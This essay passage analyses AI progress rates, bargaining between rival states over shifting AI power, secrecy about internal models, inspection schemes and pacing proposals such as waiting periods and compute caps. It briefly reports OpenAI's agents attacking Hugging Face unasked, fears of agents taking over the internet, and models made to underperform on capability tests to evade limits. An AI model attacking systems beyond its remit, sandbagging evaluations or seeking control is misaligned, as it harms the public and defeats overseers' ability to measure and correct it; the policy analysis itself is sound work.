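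METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Two governments could therefore more safely base a forecast on METR's trend than write "20 hours" into a treaty as a limit.

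Finally, companies release models at intervals, so the public gets new abilities in steps, even if a line joining the points on a chart shows steady growth. The release of Fable 5.2 raised the previous record by five points in one day, which is about four months' progress at the rate since 2024.

### A task with 200 steps

A measurement can also jump when the underlying ability improves gradually. Suppose a task has 200 steps, the model must get every one right, and its mistakes are independent. If it gets each step right with probability r, its chance of finishing the task is r²⁰⁰.

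| Reliability on each step | Chance of finishing in one try | Chance of at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 0.004 per cent | 0.04 per cent |
| 97 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 98 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 13 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 99.5 per cent | 37 per cent | 99 per cent |

The first three points of improvement achieve almost nothing. The next point and a half raises the model's success rate from one in 57 to more than one in three. If each step takes a person a minute, the full four and a half points raise the model's time horizon from about 14 minutes to 2.3 hours. At one doubling every four months, that takes a little over a year and would appear as a straight line on METR's usual logarithmic chart. Yet the model would be useless for this task for about the first five months, and eight months later it would succeed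 more than a third of the time.

The last column matters for attacks because a hacker who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success, whereas someone running a power station needs a system that works every time. When retrying is easy, the jump comes sooner and is steeper.

Real models can detect and correct some of their mistakes, so the example is too pessimistic about long tasks. It may also understate how abrupt progress can be. If a single improvement in training enabled a model with 99 per cent reliability per step to correct half of its errors, its effective reliability would rise to 99.5 per cent and its success rate on the whole task would rise from 13 to 37 per cent.

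### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about something very similar in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models.

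Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the scoring. An arithmetic test, like a smaller version of the 200-step task, usually gives no credit unless every digit is right. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

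That reply was strong, but it didn't settle the question. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models and found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the model's overall prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

For rivals watching each other, the "mirage" argument has more to do with warning than with safety. Tests that give partial credit can reveal an ability while it is still developing, so a government with the right test could see it coming. But many of the tasks that matter for power are all-or-nothing. A forged digital signature that is 95 per cent correct is worthless, while a fully correct one may give the forger access to everything the signature protects.

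### Abrupt results in 2026

The year's most striking changes were in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The same day it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

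Some of this suddenness came from the way OpenAI published its results. If it had posted them as they came in, the autumn's progress would have looked much less abrupt. Mowshowitz reports in another post, *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on around 9 per cent of them. Nobody had solved these problems before, so even that rate was historic.

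In July, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength on a logarithmic scale, so reducing a 128-bit key to 64 bits, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

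The trends predicted the general direction of these advances. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch's index, but by months' worth of progress rather than years' worth. Forecasts for mathematics were much further out. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected models to score 32 per cent on a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September, as Todd notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A government relying on Epoch's index in January would have been right to expect models to be much better at mathematics by autumn, but it could not have worked out from the index which conjectures they would settle or which codes they would break.

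### From capability to power

A jump in what AI can do may take a long time to affect anything else. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the top two models on Epoch's index met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees on real tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar case with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from index scores would have given the best models of September 2026 a time horizon of nearly 27 hours at 80 per cent reliability. Naam finds that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work, which is about 12 minutes. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead. Still, a gap that large suggests that companies need time to turn capability into useful work, and armed forces are unlikely to be quicker.

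Hardware also limits how quickly a rival can catch up. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. A Chinese laboratory that matched the best American model overnight would still have far fewer chips to run it on.

Countermeasures can completely cancel the effects of a sudden jump. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, and because nobody had deployed it, no country gained or lost anything.

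In cyber offence, however, a smooth improvement can produce a sudden change in power. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Suppose users get fixes ten days after publication, and AI needs 40 days to turn a fix into an attack. If the time AI needs halves every four months, the attacks come too late for the first eight months. After that, attackers can use every fix against users who haven't received it yet. The defender can respond by delivering fixes in two days, which would protect users for about nine more months.

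This race has already begun. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch's researchers gave the task to GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. Real damage seems to lag behind. In October, Stewart (2026) highlighted Epoch data in *The Epoch Brief* showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. Both countries can download GLM 5.3, so its abilities don't obviously favour either and instead favour whoever patches faster.

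Epoch's scores also give a rough picture of the American lead, which has been much less steady than progress at the frontier. In mid-December 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 142, and the best Chinese model in the data scored 129. Five weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139. That cut the lead from 13 points, worth about ten months of progress at the frontier's pace, to three. The lead was back to seven points in June 2025, three and a half in July, and nearly nine by late November. The scores have margins of error of several points, and the data leave out an earlier DeepSeek model that would probably have split the first drop in the lead into two smaller ones. Still, the frontier's smooth progress is a poor guide to the gap between the rivals. Because the lead both shrank and grew, Powell's single-round condition is a more useful warning here than Krainin's.

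### Weighing the evidence

The best argument for smoothness is that the largest well-documented change since 2022 was in the rate of progress. If one country's growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year and its rival's didn't, the gap between them would widen by only 0.6 points a month. Governments that met a few times a year could adjust for that if they noticed it, but they might not notice quickly. With data to the end of 2025, Epoch could place the 2024 break only within a 17-month window.

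The best argument that gradual AI progress won't let rivals renegotiate step by step is that countries don't bargain over average capability. How well each would do without an agreement depends on a few specific abilities, such as breaking codes or disabling a rival's networks. These abilities are all-or-nothing, and a general index of AI progress would give little warning of them.

The second argument seems stronger for specific abilities. But a jump upsets an agreement only if just one side gains the new ability and can use it before the next revision, and none of the public jumps of 2026 clearly met both conditions. The mathematics gave no army an obvious advantage, the code had no users, and the browser attacks were available to everyone. One year is a short record, though, and a government that had gained such an ability would have good reason to keep it secret.

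Better measurements could give negotiators more time. In the 200-step task, the success rate stays near zero for months while the error rate on each step falls steadily, so anyone tracking errors could predict the jump well before it happened. Laboratories could measure error rates in the same way for code-breaking and cyberattacks. To use these measurements in an agreement, each government would need the other's laboratories to share their results, including those for unreleased models.

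## Secrecy: what rivals can know about unreleased AI models

Two governments can adjust an agreement only to changes they know about. Suppose government A's power relative to government B grows by one point a month. If B can see each gain, they can make a small amendment every month. If A keeps its best models secret for two years and then reveals them, B learns of a 24-point shift after it has happened and must accept much worse terms or fight from a much weaker position. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to act before it knows whether A has gained anything.

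### Arming in the open and arming in secret

In Powell's and Krainin's models, A grows stronger whether or not it chooses to. In 2014 the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro published a model in the journal *International Organization* in which A decides whether to arm. According to Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, they thought this was more realistic because shifts in power that are large and fast enough to be dangerous almost always come from a decision to build new military capabilities, and hardly ever from economic growth. Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s, but neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never treated them as security threats. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a nuclear weapon would have transformed its position.

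In the model, A decides whether to invest in a capability that takes resources now and brings benefits only later. B may or may not learn of the investment, and then decides whether to strike before the capability is ready. If B waits, the capability arrives and the two sides bargain based on the new odds.

In an invented example, A and B are very patient and share the benefits equally, and a war would destroy a fifth of those benefits. A can start a programme that costs it 0.06 a year and would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent. Once the programme is finished, A could claim 0.72 of the benefits, leaving B with 0.28. If B strikes before then, each side can expect 0.4.

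If B can see the programme, B will strike, because striking gives it 0.4 and waiting gives it 0.28. A would then have 0.4 minus the cost of the programme, which is worse than the 0.5 it has now. So A never starts the programme, and there is no war. B's threat is believable only if the shift would exceed 25 points, which is also Powell's threshold for very patient states. So if a shift is large enough to guarantee war when it comes by itself, B can prevent it when A has to choose it openly. B would not fight over smaller shifts, but the two sides can bargain over those.

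If B can't see A's programme, the only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably, with A arming about 45 per cent of the time and B striking about 73 per cent of the time. If A never armed, B would never strike, so A could gain by arming. But if A always armed, B would always strike, and A would have wasted its money.

| Outcome when arming is hidden | Chance |
|---|---|
| A arms and B strikes | 33 per cent |
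| A does not arm and B strikes anyway | 40 per cent |
| A arms, B waits, and A presents a fait accompli | 12 per cent |
| A does not arm and B waits | 15 per cent |

More than half of B's strikes hit a rival that was doing nothing. The example's percentages are not forecasts, because it leaves out most of what restrains governments, above all the fear of nuclear retaliation. Against a nuclear power, the strike would more likely be sabotage. Encouragingly, detection doesn't have to be perfect to deter A. If B has an even chance of discovering the programme in time, A no longer gains by starting it. A cheaper programme is harder to deter, and if it cost A only 0.02 a year, B would need about a 63 per cent chance of discovering it.

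### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq. Saddam Hussein had no active nuclear programme, but the Bush administration believed he did. Debs and Monteiro interpret the invasion as a preventive war over a shift in power that was not happening.

Readers of Kocher's article raised two conflicting objections. One, which a commenter attributes to the political scientist David Lake, is that almost everyone in the administration was convinced Iraq was developing these weapons, so there was no uncertainty to cause a war. This doesn't weaken the theory much, because the theory depends on the arming being hidden, and a government that is wrongly certain will strike just as readily as one that is unsure. The other objection is based on reports that the CIA told the White House in 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. This is more damaging, because if the leaders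 believed the CIA, the war must have had other causes. A reply suggests that they may have suspected the source was a double agent, or given more weight to other evidence.

The model also helps explain why the United States attacked Iraq on suspicion. In the example above, B strikes if it thinks the chance that A is arming is more than about 45 per cent. If a war would destroy only a twentieth of the benefits, the threshold falls to 7 per cent. American leaders expected a short war in 2003, so they did not need to be sure that Iraq was arming. Inspections did not prevent the war. United Nations inspectors had been back in the country since November 2002 and had found no revived nuclear programme, but Washington thought Iraq was deceiving them.

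Kocher was reassuring about China, arguing that it already had nuclear weapons and that its one remaining way to shift the balance of power quickly was to build a global navy, which would take decades and be visible to everyone. This argument doesn't apply well to AI, because a laboratory can train a model in months, inside a building that looks the same from above whatever is running in it.

### Released and internal models

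The public learned what OpenAI's unreleased model could do in mathematics only because the company chose to post the results in October 2026. Outsiders could not tell how long OpenAI had had the model.

More systematic figures came in December, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan was answering OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published a similar record in November. Companies rarely share such data. The table gives some of Anthropic's numbers as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which gives somewhat higher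 numbers than Epoch does.

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (released) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (strongest released) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model is 6.9 points ahead of any publicly available model. That is a little over five months of progress at the frontier's average pace since 2024, but only two months at the pace of Anthropic's internal models, which gained 10.5 points between August and November. Faster progress makes the same capability gap a shorter delay, but a rival relying on public models would still be missing just as much.

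Even OpenAI and Anthropic know little about each other's unreleased models. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic had no capability score for OpenAI's unreleased November model. OpenAI has published that model's loss, which was 0.732 compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's figures.

Public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models have also typically been too high, according to Kaplan. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from another Chinese technology site, IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

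A government that overestimates how much compute a frontier model needs will underestimate what a rival with few chips can do. American officials who count Chinese chips and conclude that China is safely behind could be making this mistake.

### Estimates of the American lead

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. More recent figures are mixed. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

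A nine-month gap and a 3 per cent gap may be closer in size than they sound. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch's index and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. DeepSeek's score was 5 per cent lower, which amounts to nearly six months of progress at the frontier's pace. A newspaper can report these numbers correctly and call the gap either tiny or substantial.

The gap also depends on the ability in question. In July the American and British governments' AI testing institutes tried Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on cyberattack tasks. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). If cyberattack ability matters most in a crisis, the United States had a much larger lead than an average over many tests would suggest.

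All these estimates compare released models. Epoch's average gap is seven months, but suppose that American companies' internal models are two to five months ahead of their products, and that Chinese companies' are zero to five months ahead of theirs. The real gap could then be anywhere from four to twelve months. If Washington believed it was twelve and Beijing believed it was four, their demands might well add up to more than there was to divide, as happens in the bargaining models when both sides are optimistic.

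tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the current gap is the wrong thing to measure anyway if the United States is thinking of slowing down. Some Chinese capability is homegrown. The rest comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels, and would presumably grow more slowly if American progress did. Nobody has published a reliable split between the two. A government deciding whether it can afford to accept a limit on AI would need that number more than the seven months.

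### Reasons to hide a model and reasons to show it

Distillation gives American companies a strong reason to keep a model to themselves, since a rival can't train on the answers of a model it can't use. Announcing the model would also tell spies what to look for. Some abilities, such as attacking through an undiscovered software flaw, only work as a surprise.

A capability that rivals don't know about can't deter them or win concessions from them. A government that wants better terms has to convince its rival that it has become stronger, and it may need to do so soon after gaining that strength if the two sides amend their agreement often.

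Some abilities are much easier to demonstrate than others. When OpenAI published its mathematics, readers could check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it, so the company showed what the model could do while revealing little about how it worked. Demonstrating an attack, however, can make it useless. HAWK's withdrawal showed that a published attack may soon have no target, and a government that proved it could enter a rival's networks would give the rival a reason to secure them. Governments will therefore be most reluctant to reveal the abilities that would shift the balance of power most.

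A government's claim to have a powerful unreleased model is hard to believe without a demonstration, because a government with an ordinary model would gain by making the same claim. Denials are just as hard to believe, as Kocher argues about Iran, which insisted that its nuclear programme was peaceful but would have said the same if the programme were military.

A test can show that a rival has an AI model with a certain capability, but not that it has nothing better. If a Chinese laboratory lets American observers watch its model solve a hard task, they learn only that China can do at least that. This is a problem for an agreement on restraint, because each side most needs to know that the other has nothing beyond what it has declared. Saddam Hussein was similarly unable to prove that Iraq had no hidden weapons of mass destruction.

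### Ways of looking inside

The most ambitious remedy under way is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that each frontier company give a team of independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. The precedent is banking supervisors who work inside banks. The proposal is the first step in a wider plan for pacing AI development, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI has since made the same commitment, according to 机器之心.

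Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes what permanent evaluators might track, such as how much of a company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. The evaluators would come from several organisations and see roughly what the company's own risk staff see. METR has already tried a limited version of this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it answers.

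An evaluator who is on site every day is much harder to fool than one who visits. But so far these arrangements are between American companies and evaluators they agreed to admit. Beijing can read the published reports, but it has to take the evaluators' word for them. A team inside Anthropic or OpenAI also can't rule out a secret government project elsewhere.

A lighter remedy is for each side to warn the other before a large training run, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require early on. Warnings are easy to give and reveal little about methods, but they also reveal little about how capable the resulting model will be. In Kaplan's data, cited by 机器之心, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5 as Anthropic improved the later stages of training. A rival who heard only about big pretraining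 runs would have missed this improvement. Advance notice also gives a suspicious rival time to sabotage the run. In Debs and Monteiro's model, visibility keeps the peace because it gives rivals this chance to act, but a government planning a large run may not see that as an advantage.

Governments could instead agree on tests. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), two governments tested a model together, though they are allies and the model was already public. One of the tests measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete working attack. Rivals testing each other's unreleased models would have to share the test questions beforehand or trust whoever set them, and the questions might reveal which weaknesses a government knows about.

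Rivals would also have to worry that a laboratory might underperform on purpose. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a company gives up almost nothing by making its pretraining loss look worse, for example by changing how the final part of training runs. Making a capability score look worse means either spoiling the product or lying about it. This is a good reason to prefer capability scores for models on sale, but it is less convincing for a secret model, which has no customers. The laboratory could show inspectors a weakened copy and keep the full version for its own work.

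The last remedy is to monitor compute instead of models, and Anthropic's disclosure has made that look harder. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss strong models, IT之家 reports. That threshold had left out the incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls the disclosure really bad for international agreements that rely on compute. A reply notes that Anthropic said only "most" of its models, so the very strongest may have used more.

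The alarm seems early, though perhaps not by much. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40 per cent of that. Completing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, which would cost around $1 billion at the 2025 price and be hard to hide. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, however, the same model would need about 5,400 chips after one year and 900 after two. At threefold a year, it would still need about 3,600 after two. Compute monitoring probably works today for anything near the frontier, but it gets weaker every year. And as hidden programmes become cheaper, the chance of catching them must rise, according to Debs and Monteiro's logic.

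### Whether inspection gives away what it checks

METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic provides some direct evidence of what rivals can know. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that it had seen something important and withheld it, but even this was sometimes difficult to do without revealing the secret.

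So the evidence that best shows how fast a laboratory is moving is largely the same evidence that would help a competitor catch up. By contrast, when METR examined earlier in the year whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, it said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions noted in the report. The difference is probably due to the question being asked. Inspectors may be able to report safely on whether a laboratory is following a rule, but rivals who renegotiate step by step also need to know how quickly each side is advancing, which is more sensitive information.

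The choice of inspector makes this worse. Anthropic could show METR its secrets because it trusted METR to keep them, but Chinese officials would want inspectors who reported to Beijing. Missile inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how to build one, but a researcher inspecting an AI company could learn a new training method from an hour's conversation and take that knowledge home without copying any files.

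Whether a leading country should accept some leakage depends on what it is trying to prevent. In the earlier example of hidden arming, A could expect about 0.43 of the benefits on average, compared with 0.5 when B could see everything. A would gain from letting inspectors in as long as leaks took away less than about 7 per cent of the benefits. If a breakdown would destroy only 2 per cent of the total, that limit falls below 1 per cent, and a lead in AI may easily be worth more. Governments have good reason to open their laboratories if they fear war or a loss of control, but very little if they expect only an expensive race.

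Inspectors could leak less by reporting only a few agreed numbers, such as test scores or the share of compute going to each kind of work. But even a number can help a rival. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's compute figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家. Anthropic revealed that 10²⁶ operations had been more than enough for some frontier models, so every laboratory with that much compute, including those in China, learned that chips were not the only thing holding it back.

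## Proposals and simulations: limiting the speed of AI progress

In Chadefaux's model, rivals can avoid war by bargaining over power itself. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning jumped from 50 to 90 per cent, and B preferred a breakdown worth 4 to a peace worth 3.52. If A gives up enough strength to hold its chance at 83 per cent, and still hands B everything in the first year, peace is worth slightly more than 4 to B, so B accepts. A also benefits, getting about 6 instead of the 4 it could expect from fighting at even odds.

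States have sometimes made bargains like this. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy to rival Britain's and had the money to overtake it. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux's other main example is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and German coal and steel under a joint authority. West Germany's economy could keep growing, and France would have early warning if West Germany began using that growth to build weapons.

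Two governments could likewise agree on how fast AI advances, so that they would have less to renegotiate each time they met.

### From Plan A to the November essay

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping progress. The idea became mainstream in the second half of 2026. On 9 July the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which governments cooperate to greatly slow AI development. A day later, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the group still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. He also complained that nobody had worked through the rival plans in as much depth, which made their difficulties hard to find.

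Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), they wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.

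Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September. He wanted to slow down because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because safety researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. Now he thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

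His plan began with placing outside evaluators in each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements, and the United States would seek an understanding with China.

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible American law that would include a speed limit on self-improving AI. Amodei still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

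Nearly all these authors want time to make AI safe. Keeping shifts in power small enough to negotiate over is a separate benefit, and a policy can provide one without the other. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled an AI company that divides its chips between serving customers, safety research and making AI more capable. In the baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety research cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. This result was within one percentage point of that from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research. Taking computing power only from customers would not change when new capabilities arrive, so relative power would keep shifting as fast as before.

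### What each limit measures

The proposals rely on four main kinds of limit.

| Limit | What an auditor checks | How a company might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | Share of chip time spent on making AI more capable | Use chips outside the audit, or label the work as something else |
| Waiting period | When a model was registered, and what the company has used it for | Call a new model a minor update |
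| Limit on capability | Scores on agreed tests | Make the model underperform when tested |
| Pause in training | Whether any chips are training frontier models | Store up data and better methods for the next run |

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a cap on research compute. A company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs by whether they helped make AI more capable. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities would cut that to about 19 per cent, while the share serving customers would rise from 19 to 51 per cent.

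Sorting the jobs is the hard part, because plenty of safety research also makes models more useful. A company can also train a new model on the answers an existing one gives customers, so work that looks like ordinary business may also be research. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company capped at 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent.

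An earlier proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would avoid some of the sorting problem by requiring publication. Companies would spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and perhaps 25 per cent on safety research, and would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could read. But if the rules required too much openness, companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to the models people use.

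A waiting period is simpler. Amodei suggests that a company wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by the forum writer annawang (2026), proposes that the company send an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of the exact model, and that the wait start when the auditor receives it. Until the wait ended, the company could use that version only for safety testing.

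Because the wait applies only to "significantly more capable" models, a company could use a form of salami tactics to avoid it, releasing ten small improvements that each fall below the threshold. annawang proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up, and penalising companies that wrongly claim an exemption.

Capability limits address the danger more directly, but they work only if the tests measure ability accurately. A government could forbid companies to do AI research with any model that scores above a certain level on Epoch's index. But a company might get around this limit by training its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which should reveal any hidden ability, and by having other AIs search the company's records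 for evidence of it.

If institutions could run it well, the group would prefer a system that limits estimated risk instead. Independent assessors might hold each company to a 1 per cent chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. Three companies at that limit would together run about a 40 per cent risk over 17 months, which shows how bad the group thinks the alternative is. The estimates would be subjective, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked, while a cap on compute would treat every company alike. This subjectivity seems close to disqualifying for two rival governments, since each would distrust the other's assessors.

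The bluntest way to limit AI progress is to pause it. The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Auditors would have few uses of compute to classify, but researchers could still develop ideas during the pause, and companies could generate training data before it began.

### How much delay the simulations find

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what Amodei's proposals would achieve. The table also includes a companion estimate by Larsen and Dean (2026) of what a cap on research compute would do.

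| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 15 per cent cap on research compute | About a year, for the "intelligence explosion" as a whole | No separate figure |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and the delay could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). It has also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, and Amodei said he might extend this if safety and security had not improved enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Lifland, who understands the six weeks as a delay to the start of training,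 estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods.

All these figures are medians from wide distributions. Lifland also made generous assumptions about the waiting periods. In his simulations, the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's rule would cover only significant ones. For the 14-day figures, he assumed that the wait stays in place throughout AI's takeover of AI research.

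Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, and they conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hopes for. Their run is a useful check on the arithmetic, but any errors in the model would affect both their results and the group's.

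A waiting period delays progress by so little because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is nearly as good. The delay grows as each slightly weaker model helps to produce the next, so the later milestone is delayed more. A simplified calculation, much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, illustrates this. Suppose research speed is proportional to the capability of the model doing the research, and capability would otherwise double every four months. Using models that are two months old then increases the doubling time to about 5.2 months. If capability would otherwise double every month, the same two-month lag increases the doubling time to two months.

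So a waiting period hardly affects a laboratory where AI contributes little to research, but holds back one where AI does most of it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) see this as a reason to combine the waiting period with a compute cap, which would slow progress immediately, while the waiting period would become more useful later. If they had to choose one, they would slightly favour the cap.

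Renegotiation depends more on how fast relative power shifts than on when AI reaches some milestone. In the earlier illustration, relative power moved by one point a month, so it shifted 14 points during a 14-month amendment procedure. If this shift slowed in proportion to AI progress, a two-month wait in the four-month case would reduce it to about 11 points, and a cap that halved the speed of research would reduce it to seven. Both are still well above the two-point threshold. Pacing would therefore have to come with a much quicker way of amending the agreement. Even then, if both governments were very patient, the total shift could break the agreement however slowly it came.

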